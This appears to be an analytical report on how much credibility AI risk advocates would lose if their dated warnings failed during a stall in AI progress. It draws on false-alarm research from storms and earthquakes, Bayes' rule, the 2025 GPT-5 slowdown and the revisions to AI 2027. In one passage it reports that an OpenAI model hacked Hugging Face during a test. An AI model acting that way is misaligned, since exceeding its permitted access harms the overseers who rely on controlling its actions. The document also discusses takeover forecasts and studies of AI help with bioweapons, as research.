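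Coxon's claim is about what other people believe, so a stall would make those beliefs look mistaken without making his account of them false. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the extinction forecast is absurd but accepts that Coxon can testify to thinking inside the companies. The forecast's deadline is also unclear. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", but according to Marcus, he told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might be gone in five years, which would be 2031.

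Anthropic's claim about cyberattacks would still hold if AI progress stalled, because models that can already help attackers would keep that ability. Its weakness is its source, the company's own investigation, which Anthropic published while preparing to sell shares to the public. A register could note whether anyone outside the company had confirmed the claim.

### How much a miss should cost

The earlier example of Bayes' rule compared an advocate with a sceptic. The same rule can put a price on any missed warning. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a warner is informed, meaning that the warner's probabilities reflect real knowledge of the danger. If so, the event has the stated probability p. If the warner is uninformed, it has only the probability q that someone without special knowledge would give. When the event fails to happen, the observer should multiply the odds that the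 warner is informed by

(1 − p) / (1 − q)

The top of the fraction is the chance of a quiet outcome if the warner is informed, and the bottom is the chance if the warner is not. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the warner is informed, or 50 per cent confidence, and let q be 2 per cent. After a warning of a 30 per cent chance, a quiet outcome multiplies those odds by 0.70 / 0.98, or 0.71, which lowers the observer's confidence to 42 per cent.

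| What the observer sees | Odds multiplied by | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One missed 10% warning | 0.92 | 48% |
| One missed 30% warning | 0.71 | 42% |
| One missed 50% warning | 0.51 | 34% |
| One missed 90% warning | 0.10 | 9% |
| Five missed yearly 10% warnings | 0.65 | 40% |

The choice of q matters little for modest warnings. Since q cannot be less than zero, a single missed 10 per cent warning cannot reduce the odds by more than a tenth. An official who stopped listening to Hubinger altogether because humans were still alive in 2036 would be overreacting, unless there were other reasons to doubt him. But someone who gave a 90 per cent warning that missed should lose most of the trust it had attracted.

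Credibility losses from repeated warnings accumulate. If Christiano gave a 10 per cent risk of takeover every year for five quiet years, the observer's confidence would fall to about 40 per cent, but he would probably not keep repeating that figure during an obvious stall. A warner who lowered the figure as progress slowed would lose less under the rule, and would deserve to, because responding to evidence is part of being informed. The register should therefore keep both the old and the new figures, including revisions to dated forecasts such as *AI 2027*.

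A careless observer could also penalize the same mistake twice. Christiano's forecasts of superintelligence and takeover both depend on rapid progress. Multiplying the full penalties for the two misses would leave him with about 26 per cent confidence, which is too harsh because a year without superintelligence already makes a takeover in the next two years less likely. Similarly, when a dozen researchers repeat one another's estimate and it turns out wrong, that is closer to one failure than to twelve.

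The rule also means that anyone who warns only about extinction can keep or lose credibility but never gain it. If a 10 per cent warning came true, the odds would rise fivefold (0.10 / 0.02), far more than five misses would take away, but nobody would be left to credit the forecast. Advocates who want a record that others can check need to forecast smaller events as well, such as what models will be able to do next year.

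All this describes how a careful observer should respond. How audiences actually react to false alarms is a question for experiments and surveys.

### Why sound warnings often fail

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. Over a hundred such warnings, such a forecaster would produce about ninety false alarms. Three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but this does not show that the forecasters are bad at their job, because well-calibrated forecasters would produce the same rate if they issued warnings at an average probability of 25 per cent.

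Warning about an unlikely harm makes sense when the harm is large and the precaution is cheap. A £1 million precaution that would prevent a £20 million loss is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 5 per cent. Someone who reliably identified 6 per cent risks of this kind would raise a false alarm 94 times in 100 and still save money for anyone who listened.

The reasoning is sound, but it could excuse almost any failed warning. Telling a calibrated forecaster from a careless one requires many forecasts and a record of how they turned out. Extinction forecasts can't supply that record, so listeners have to judge Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate by his arguments or by how well he has forecast other things. The same estimate could also justify an extra round of tests before a model's release more easily than a halt to development across the industry, because the tests would be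 far less disruptive.

### Have the alarms failed?

Critics were already accusing advocates of crying wolf in autumn 2026, while AI was progressing fast. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, by the political scientist Mueller (2026), lists warnings of catastrophe going back to the First World War. In 1979, for example, Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller says that alarmists later worried about Japan, China and terrorism and have now settled on AI. He adds that those who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction will be able to announce that they were "90 percent right" if humanity is still here in ten years.

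The joke has some force, because a modest probability is hard to refute. But surviving the decade would not prove Hubinger right, and by the rule above it should slightly lower an observer's confidence in him. Morgenthau was close to certain, so he should have lost nearly all his credibility, a difference Mueller partly acknowledges when he calls the AI alarmists "more cagey". Mueller's list also includes only failures, and a fair count would need the warnings that came true, such as those in the 1930s about German rearmament. He also quotes with approval a newspaper's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, but societies seldom decide that unless somebody has warned them.

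In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises the power of the product. He lists alarms about lost jobs, imminent risks and loss of control, and says none has come to pass. For the "imminent" risks, he links to a news report on the 2023 extinction statement, which gave no date. He also includes promises unrelated to AI risk, such as Bill Gates's prediction that spam would disappear within two years. By the time Jones wrote, an incident relevant to loss of control had occurred. In July 2026, as Maxwell notes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. This was far short of a takeover, but advocates had said to expect smaller events of this kind.

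Jones is more persuasive about how the public receives warnings. He argues that when the people raising the alarm also sell the product, the public can't tell whether they are warning of a real catastrophe or promoting a share offering. He considers AI-made bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure serious dangers and fears that constant exaggeration will make people ignore them.

Marcus objects mainly to the argument that AI will cause human extinction and to that argument's effects, and less to the record of past forecasts. He says he has never seen anyone explain in detail how a superintelligent machine would kill every human. He also thinks a decade of talk about extinction has made the leading AI companies richer. A stall would support his view only on timing, since he rejects extinction by 2030 but expects superintelligence eventually.

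Defenders reply that critics rarely cite a specific prediction that has failed. One defender asked for examples on Twitter and received none that seemed to qualify, though fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many probably sympathised. The replies did mention groups that had proposed strict rules for models that now look weak. Proposing a rule for a possible danger differs from predicting a disaster, but a minister who had used political capital on such a rule might not care about the difference. The same defender conceded that it would be fair to say advocates had cried wolf if AI able to disempower humanity did not appear within ten years.

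Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 researchers and advocates after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. It reports that most had slightly lengthened their timelines but were no less worried. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the interviewer that human-level AI at any time in the next 30 years would justify having many people work on the problem.

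That defence works for Russell and Toner, and a five-year stall would barely weaken it. It would work less well for advocates as a group after the autumn of 2026. Christiano opened his Toronto lectures with the three-year warning and called it "the most important sentence". Hubinger's estimate had 37 million views, according to Marcus's copy of the post. How soon the danger is expected also affects what advocates can ask for. A danger 30 years away justifies research and well-staffed safety institutes, but it gives weaker support to Christiano's call for developers to stop improving their training algorithms immediately.

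Some people in the AI safety community think visible progress would protect advocates even if transformative AI (AI that reshapes the whole of society) were 20 or 30 years away. They argue that AI would still be doing impressive things in the early 2030s and people would expect more to come, so few would regard the 2023 warnings as false alarms. Others answer that people would enjoy the benefits, see no catastrophe and conclude that advocates had held back something wonderful.

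A scaling stall would remove much of this protection, because the argument relies on people seeing AI improve. Some would remain, because businesses would keep finding uses for existing models, and the models of 2027 would still be far more capable than those of 2023. People would probably still think AI was important, and they could see any harm it was doing. But they would have less reason to believe it was becoming uncontrollable, since that belief depends on AI continuing to improve. Visible uses of AI would therefore protect warnings about misuse much better than warnings about takeover. The protection would also fade over time, because the public might see one year without progress as a pause but would be unlikely to see six that way.

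### The warning about pathogens

The clearest account of a warning that damaged advocates' credibility is Leicht (2024), *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. It describes how advocates used the danger of AI-designed pathogens to make an abstract risk vivid for policymakers. Their organisations usually hedged carefully, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage, and some decision-makers felt more urgency than the evidence justified. When studies then suggested that existing models posed limited biological risk, advocates who had emphasised the danger lost credibility.

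Leicht names no officials and doesn't measure any change in trust, so this is the testimony of one well-placed observer. It is still useful because the advocates he describes lost credibility without a stall. AI was improving quickly, but the next study's findings differed from what officials thought they had heard.

Later evidence has partly supported both sides. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a real laboratory in summer 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled making a virus. About half could use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a difference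 that could easily be due to chance. However, the AI users tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and so few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect.

By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Practical skill might explain the gap between the two studies, but weak models also contributed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the laboratory trial's transcripts and found that mid-2025 models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect a new trial could find a larger effect.

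An official who concluded in 2024 that AI gave novices little help with biological weapons was probably right about that year's models, but the same conclusion would be much harder to defend in late 2026. Amodei's 2023 warning is hard to judge for a similar reason. The laboratory trial counts against it at the two-year mark, but nobody has published a comparable trial of the models available at the three-year mark. He also gave no number for "substantial".

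Current claims about biology still mix the present with the future. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70 per cent said AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. A stall could contradict the forecast without contradicting the claim about the present, and the combined figure does not show how many experts held each view. Anthropic was more careful when it disclosed five cases of possible misuse in biology that September. It said they were evidence of serious research efforts linked to states of concern that regularly got around its controls, but not of an imminent threat.

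A stall would make the biological question easier to settle. Researchers struggle to keep up while new models appear every few months, and the models in the 2025 trial were outdated by the time its results were published. If the best models stayed much the same for three years, a safety institute could repeat the trial with more people and publish results while those models were still in use. If the trial clearly showed danger, advocates would have evidence that did not depend on any timeline. A clear finding of no effect would justify some of the distrust Leicht described.

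## Estimating how much trust a false alarm costs

By Bayes' rule, a single false alarm should reduce trust in the warner only slightly if the warning gave a modest probability. Real audiences don't do this calculation, and psychologists and disaster researchers have spent more than four decades studying how they respond. The evidence, mostly from storms, suggests that false alarms often reduce trust but seldom eliminate it, and that people who distrust an official may still protect themselves.

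### When a warning deserves action

The earlier example of a £1 million precaution against a £20 million loss applied what decision researchers call the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of protection, L the loss that protection would avoid, and p the probability that the harm will occur. Someone who wants the best average result should pay for protection if

p > C / L

because the expected loss from doing nothing, p × L, is then greater than C.

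LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, based an experiment on this rule. Students played a manager who decides each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads brought a $5,000 penalty, so the manager should have salted whenever the chance of a freeze exceeded 1,000 / 5,000, or 20 per cent. Leaving the roads unsalted cost an average of $1,500 at a 30 per cent chance of a freeze, so salting saved $500, but an average of $500 at a 10 per cent chance, so salting wasted $500.

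A computerised adviser told the students when to salt, and LeClerc varied its threshold between groups. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The cost column below counts $1,000 for each salting and $5,000 for each freeze the adviser missed.

| Adviser recommends salt at a freeze chance of | Nights with a recommendation | False alarms | Cost of always following the advice | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
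|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 68% | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 64% | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 60% | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 53% | $70,000 | 2.76 |

Nearly two-thirds of the best adviser's recommendations to salt were false alarms. The adviser with the fewest false alarms missed 11 of the 18 freezes and was the most expensive to follow, yet students trusted it at least as much as the others. A safety institute that warned only when it was nearly certain might likewise protect its reputation while becoming less useful.

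The rule depends on how much of the loss a precaution would prevent. If salt had prevented only half of the $5,000 in damage, the threshold would have doubled to 40 per cent. Two ministers could agree that AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and still disagree about a proposed law because one thinks it wouldn't work. So a minister who opposes the law advocates want may still believe their warning.

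### Laboratory experiments

Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, reported a long series of experiments on how false alarms affect fear and protective behaviour. In some of them, participants expected an electric shock at the end of three warnings that lasted three minutes in all, and they could act to protect themselves at any point before it. Breznitz noted that most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, when they had little to go on except their earlier experience of the alarms. A shock due in three minutes is frightening in a way that a report about the 2030s is not, so a scenario writer can't use these experiments to estimate how large the effect of false alarms would be in politics.

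People seem to respond less often to less reliable alarms, a cry-wolf effect, but they don't ignore them entirely. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) tested 138 students with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students answered only some of the alarms, at a rate that roughly matched the share that were true.

In LeClerc's experiment, trust fell from 2.63 to 2.33 when the adviser's threshold dropped from 20 to 10 per cent and nine more of its recommendations were false. The drop was small on a six-point scale, and it left trust about the same as among students who had a plain temperature forecast and no adviser (2.37). The adviser's influence on decisions fell more steeply, from 1.16 to 1.05 on a compliance score where 1.00 means the advice changed nothing. But the adviser with the lower threshold also gave worse advice, recommending salt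 on nights when it wasn't worth the money, so some students were right to ignore it.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports that a slightly lower false-alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance or decisions. Telling students the probability of a freeze improved both and raised average trust across all the advisers from 2.49 to 2.74. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn considered the cry-wolf effect moderate and called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

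An earlier experiment in the dissertation is more worrying for anyone who has already lost an audience's trust. Some students saw a series of forecasts with large errors, then a series with small ones, and their trust did not recover when the forecasts improved.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared probabilities with flat recommendations in a game that 240 students played for 100 rounds. In each round, students could pay 25 or 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. Some saw the probability of the loss, some saw only advice to pay or take the risk, and others saw both or neither. Recommendations worked better when the recommended action was what would have been best without any forecast, while probabilities were better at persuading students to depart from that action. The cry-wolf effect was stronger for recommendations, probably because they sounded more certain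 than they were.

Advocates usually want governments to do something they otherwise wouldn't, and flat recommendations did worse in that situation. The Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause was a flat recommendation, while Hubinger, by saying "more than 10 per cent", at least let listeners know that he thought survival more likely. The comparison is loose because the students could learn over a hundred rounds how far to trust the numbers, which nobody can do with forecasts of extinction.

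### Hurricanes, tornadoes and an earthquake that never came

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, interviewers working for Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned 271 people at shops in two South Carolina resorts. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports that 42 per cent of them had left for Bertha and 60 per cent for Fran. The increase doesn't prove that the first false alarm did no harm, because Fran was the stronger storm.

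People's plans for the next hurricane are more informative. About a third said they would leave, 48 per cent said it would depend, and 21 per cent said they would stay. Of those who would stay, 81 per cent had stayed both times in 1996. Most thought their homes were safe, and only a few blamed false alarms.

Residents were no less willing to evacuate after the false alarms, but they may have trusted officials less. Dow reported a "significant reduction in the credibility of governmental officials". Between 15 and 18 per cent of residents named the Weather Channel, a television station, as their most reliable source, while 6 to 8 per cent named the governor's office. However, nobody had surveyed these residents before Bertha, so the governor may have had little credibility to begin with.

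Baker's review of surveys from at least twelve hurricanes between 1961 and 1989 also found that false alarms had little effect on behaviour. He concluded that the great majority of people who evacuate unnecessarily will leave again in a future threat, according to *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication on Warnings for Public Protective Actions* (Mileti, Bandy and colleagues, 2006).

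*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that prove false. It estimated that otherwise similar tornadoes caused 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The study did not measure trust directly, but the obvious explanation is that some people ignored the warnings or reacted too slowly.

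Two large survey studies then reached different results. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. According to Lim and colleagues, that study found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action, although their own estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the actual figure. Lim and colleagues ran four surveys in 2016, with 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states. Actual ratios did not predict whether people had taken protective action, but people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken it.

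Of these cases, a failed earthquake prediction is the closest to a dated AI forecast. Atwood and Major (1998) questioned a panel of people about it. Afterwards, according to Mileti and colleagues, 46.7 per cent said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction and 16.7 per cent said they would pay more. Atwood and Major thought the news media had contributed substantially to this reaction but escaped any blame for it. During an AI stall, newspapers that had run the most alarming headlines could likewise report the advocates' embarrassment as if they had played no part in it.

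Trust can fall much further when an alarm malfunctions. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small city in Washington state where the siren for a nearby dam has gone off by mistake eight times. One resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew waiting was probably wrong. A few interviews can't show how common her reaction is, but eight alarms with no danger behind them test trust more harshly than two hurricanes that struck the next state.

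### Why the studies disagree

The tornado researchers were partly measuring different things. The people Lim and colleagues surveyed estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39 per cent on average, while the true average was about 87 per cent, and their estimates were unrelated to the true ratios. Studies of true ratios therefore test the effect of less reliable warnings, while studies of perceived ratios test the effect of believing that warnings are unreliable. That belief may even result from the behaviour, since people who have taken shelter several times are more likely to remember that no tornado came.

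The 2016 surveys may also have missed a real effect of the true false-alarm ratios. About 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, so few had a reliable warning system to compare with. Phone alerts and social media had also spread since Trainor and colleagues collected their data, making warnings easier to check. In 2016, 55 per cent of respondents said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act on the next warning.

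Stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour. In the same surveys, 58 per cent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, yet 44 per cent said it would make them more critical of those warnings. Some people evidently agreed with both, which is not contradictory, but a researcher could suggest different conclusions depending on which figure they reported. The 46.7 per cent in the earthquake study is also a stated intention, and people's irritation might have faded by the time of the next prediction.

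How far off the warning was also matters. Bertha and Fran were near misses in the everyday sense, because South Carolinians could see the damage in the neighboring state. Trainor and colleagues found that some people put a tornado that changed direction or strength in a separate category from false alarms. The predicted earthquake never happened, so the people who had taken it seriously had no damage to cite in their defense.

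Explaining a false alarm afterwards seems to help if the explanation deals with its causes. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for the UCL Warning Research Centre, advises that a single false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened. Repeated false alarms are more dangerous. Bolton and Katok had little success with telling students how the game produced its recommendations, which apparently did not make up for the lack of probabilities in each round. An advocate whose forecast failed would therefore do better to explain what stopped AI progress than to repeat how carefully they made the forecast.

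### Carrying the findings over to AI

People hear tornado warnings often enough to learn from them. The counties in the 2016 surveys had received an average of about a dozen each in five years, and each warning was over within hours. Prominent AI forecasts are few, and some can't be checked for a decade. Most people would judge advocates on one or two memorable misses, so the earthquake study is a better guide than the tornado studies, even though it covers only one event.

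A ten-year wait could soften the reaction, because by the time a forecast expired, some of the officials who had heard it would have changed jobs and the forecaster might have revised it more than once. But critics could say every year before the deadline that nothing had happened. A slow stall also gives advocates no single moment to explain what went wrong, and it might not bring the relief and gratitude that people reported in 2016 when a tornado failed to appear.

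Storm forecasters also have the advantage that coastal residents still expect hurricanes after a false alarm. An AI takeover has never happened, so some listeners would treat a missed prediction as evidence that one never could. Harmful incidents short of a takeover might help advocates as the damage in North Carolina helped the forecasters, if people saw them as the same kind of danger. A stall without such incidents would be more like the earthquake case.

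In South Carolina, residents who had lost faith in the governor could still get good information about the same hurricane from the Weather Channel. An official who stopped trusting AI risk advocates could turn to AI companies, sceptical academics or a safety institute, but these sources would disagree with one another. Losing trust in advocates could therefore change what the official did far more than losing trust in the governor changed what coastal residents did.

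Politicians also have different reasons for listening to forecasts than a family that wants to know whether to shelter from a tornado. A legislator under pressure from AI companies may already want to vote against a safety law and use a failed forecast as an excuse, even if it changed nobody's mind. Experiments that pay students for good decisions can't detect this use of a false alarm. Fear of blame may instead make politicians more willing to act on warnings. Weather forecasters warn too often partly because people blame them more for missing a storm than for a false alarm, and a minister who closed a safety institute shortly before an AI disaster would face the same kind of blame.

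Warnings about new technologies are more like AI warnings in these respects than storm warnings are. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur studied 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971, over products such as the pesticide DDT, fluoridated water and birth control pills. Like AI warnings, these had sponsors with biases, and it could take decades to find out who was right. Mazur says that false warnings reduce regulators' credibility and make it harder to deal with the next alarm. His main subject is how to tell true warnings from false ones early, so his work supports the claim that false alarms reduce trust but not any particular estimate of how much.

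### How large a loss to write

A scenario in which one well-publicised forecast fails could reasonably have between a tenth and a half of the audience say they will pay less attention next time. The upper figure comes from the earthquake study, and the lower one is a guess based on how few people in South Carolina mentioned false alarms. A writer who wants a larger loss of trust could have several forecasts fail in a row, with no explanation that the public accepts.

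Advocates could also realistically lose more trust than their proposals lose support. Legislators might stop inviting a forecaster to hearings but keep a requirement to test new models, just as South Carolinians rated the governor's office poorly but kept making evacuation plans. The reverse could happen too, if lobbying defeats a law but its supporters keep their reputations.

A total collapse, in which nobody listens to any advocate about any risk, goes well beyond these findings. False alarms alone did not have that effect on the students or on most coastal residents. A writer who needs a collapse would need to add another cause, such as leaked messages in which advocates admit to exaggerating, though none of these studies tested the effect of that sort of bad faith.

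The hurricane studies also don't prove that advocates have nothing to fear. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures suggest that even a partial loss of response to warnings can be deadly, and the students in LeClerc's study did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

Christiano's forecast could provide a direct test, because its one-year period for superintelligence ends in November 2027. Researchers could survey the same officials and voters shortly before that date and again a few months later, asking separately about Christiano, AI researchers in general and particular safeguards. If superintelligence had not arrived, the change in their answers would show how far the damage from one missed forecast spreads to people who never made it.

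## Checking the account against the slowdown perceived in 2025

AI has had one recent perceived stall, which lasted about six months, from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 until early 2026, when new models impressed many of the people who had been losing interest. Capabilities kept improving throughout, so the episode provides little evidence about a scaling stall. It does show how opponents of AI risk advocates used the disappointment, and how quickly they did so.

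### A disappointing launch

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate in any subject a user might raise. But users ran into bugs and found that OpenAI had withdrawn its older models without warning, a decision it soon reversed. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that more than 4,000 people signed a petition to get one of those models back. By the end of August, *New Scientist* had reported that progress seemed to be slowing, and the *Financial Times* had asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

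Newport made the best technical case for a slowdown. The leaps in GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. When larger models and more text began to bring smaller gains, companies turned to further training on specific kinds of tasks. Newport argued that this improved benchmark scores without the broad jumps in usefulness that people had come to expect.

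The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that critics were making the wrong comparison. They compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas people had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. On a test of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 per cent and GPT-5 solved 65 per cent.

Lovely also looked at the length of task a model can complete half the time, as measured by METR. It rose from nine seconds for GPT-3 to five minutes for GPT-4, then to two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Lovely conceded that a 33-fold increase followed by a 27-fold one might suggest a relative slowdown. But GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 only 29 months after GPT-4. The task length doubled about every 6.7 months at first and every 6.1 months later, so progress on this measure had sped up slightly.

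Some press coverage made the slowdown look more certain than it was. The *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, as saying it made sense to focus on applications of AI over abstract ideas. It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly". The paper restored the sentence after he complained, but many readers had already seen the shorter version.

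### Two officials declare the warnings wrong

On 9 August, two days after the launch, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The full post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), was more careful. In it, Sacks praised the continuing progress and admitted that the situation "could change".

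Sacks rejected the idea of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes superintelligent. He pointed out that the leading companies' models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. He also thought predictions of mass job losses were overhyped, because models still couldn't set their own goals and needed constant prompting and checking.

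Close competition between AI companies was reasonable evidence against a runaway leader in August 2025. But *AI 2027*, the best-known take-off forecast, had put the take-off in 2027, so Sacks was declaring a false alarm well over a year before that date. Close competition is also weak evidence on whether criminals could misuse the companies' models, or whether any company could control a far more capable one.

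Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote on X that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever humans can. Krishnan posted this by 9 September, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025).

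Mowshowitz replied that it depended on what Krishnan meant by "imminent". He thought Krishnan had a point if he meant within six months or a year, but a single model from one company couldn't rule out a timeline of several years, which matters more for policy. Mowshowitz imagined someone who heard in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war was rising, then announced in 1911 that the danger was fading because no war had come. Vague wording can make critics' claims hard to disprove, as well as advocates', so a register of warnings should also include claims like Krishnan's, with the date by which events could prove them wrong.

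### How advocates responded

*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, based on 20 interviews that Lovely conducted for *MIT Technology Review* late in 2025, reports that most advocates had slightly longer timelines but remained committed to their cause. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." Geoffrey Hinton thought the biggest recent change was that people who were hard to dismiss now called AI dangerous. He gave the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had recently joined him in discussing the risks with Shanghai's party secretary.

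Many of them worried Washington was overreacting to a short-term disappointment. They feared for the EU's AI Act, California's new safety law, SB 53, and the interest some members of Congress had begun to take in AGI. Kokotajlo thought AI policy seemed to be getting worse and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

The interviews are good evidence that a short disappointment did not make leading advocates give up. They can't show whether officials still trusted those advocates. Lovely chose people who were active in the field, so the interviews probably missed anyone who had quietly left it.

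In his August post *GPT-5*, Mowshowitz thought the greatest danger was that a government might wrongly believe progress had stopped and so stop preparing for AGI. He called the episode a reverse DeepSeek moment. In January 2025, many people had overestimated a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly because of misleading stories about its cost, and he thought people were now underestimating GPT-5 for similarly poor reasons.

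Lovely blamed the perceived slowdown on the way companies release models. OpenAI had defended releasing improvements in small steps as a way to give society time to adapt. But each step now looked unimpressive, and most people couldn't see gains in advanced mathematics or programming. On this view, a perceived stall could recur whenever a heavily promoted model was only somewhat better than the last one.

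### The *AI 2027* authors change their dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave critics an easier target than GPT-5 because it had a year in its title. It describes a future in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered that year the most likely, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving, were later. They added a note explaining this in November 2025, when the confusion was already widespread.

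AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, when they published *AI 2027* | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | No new figure | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | No new figure |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
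| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. GPT-5 can't have caused all of this change, because Lifland's median had already moved by two years in July. The authors had also underestimated how much harder AI improvements become to find as the easier ones run out. Correcting this added one or two years, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that works on AI risk.

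On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of AGI also slipped during 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033. 80,000 Hours gives technical reasons for the change. Companies had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also make them good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from giving them more time to think, which is expensive to increase. So people had good reason to expect slower progress, but not to think it had stopped.

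News reports made the revision look larger than it was. *The Guardian* reported that an expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* (2026) accused the forecasters of "backpedaling". AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in its old forecast with the median in its new one. Some had also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo.

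Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) quotes Krishnan's December 2025 comment that "timelines keep expanding". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon answered Kokotajlo's revision with "bro what". Transformer generally takes AI safety seriously, but it included the revision in that list too. Even people who knew the field well found it hard to defend a scenario called *AI 2027* whose authors expected AGI later.

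The forecasters had revised their estimates in response to evidence, as forecasters should, but news coverage treated the revision as a failure. They might have lost less credibility if they had put their median estimates in the headline or chosen a title without a date. But either change would also have made the scenario less memorable, and perhaps far fewer people would have read it.

### Did the launch change policy?

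If the launch turned governments against safety rules, governments should have made decisions afterwards that they weren't already moving towards. The table lists some of the main decisions from the following months. It includes controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which many advocates support as a way to limit who can train powerful models.

| Date | Decision | Effect on safeguards | Under way before the launch? |
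|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The United States lets Nvidia sell H20 chips to China | Weakens export controls | Yes; Nvidia announced the change in July |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Strengthens rules | Yes; the bill dated from January |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes delaying parts of the AI Act | Weakens rules | Yes; companies were asking for a delay by July |
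| December 2025 | Congress again declines to override state AI laws | Preserves state rules | Yes; the Senate rejected an earlier attempt in July |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 chip to China | Weakens export controls | Partly; chip exports were a priority, but this went further |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders officials to challenge state AI laws | Weakens rules | Yes; his allies in Congress had already tried to override them |
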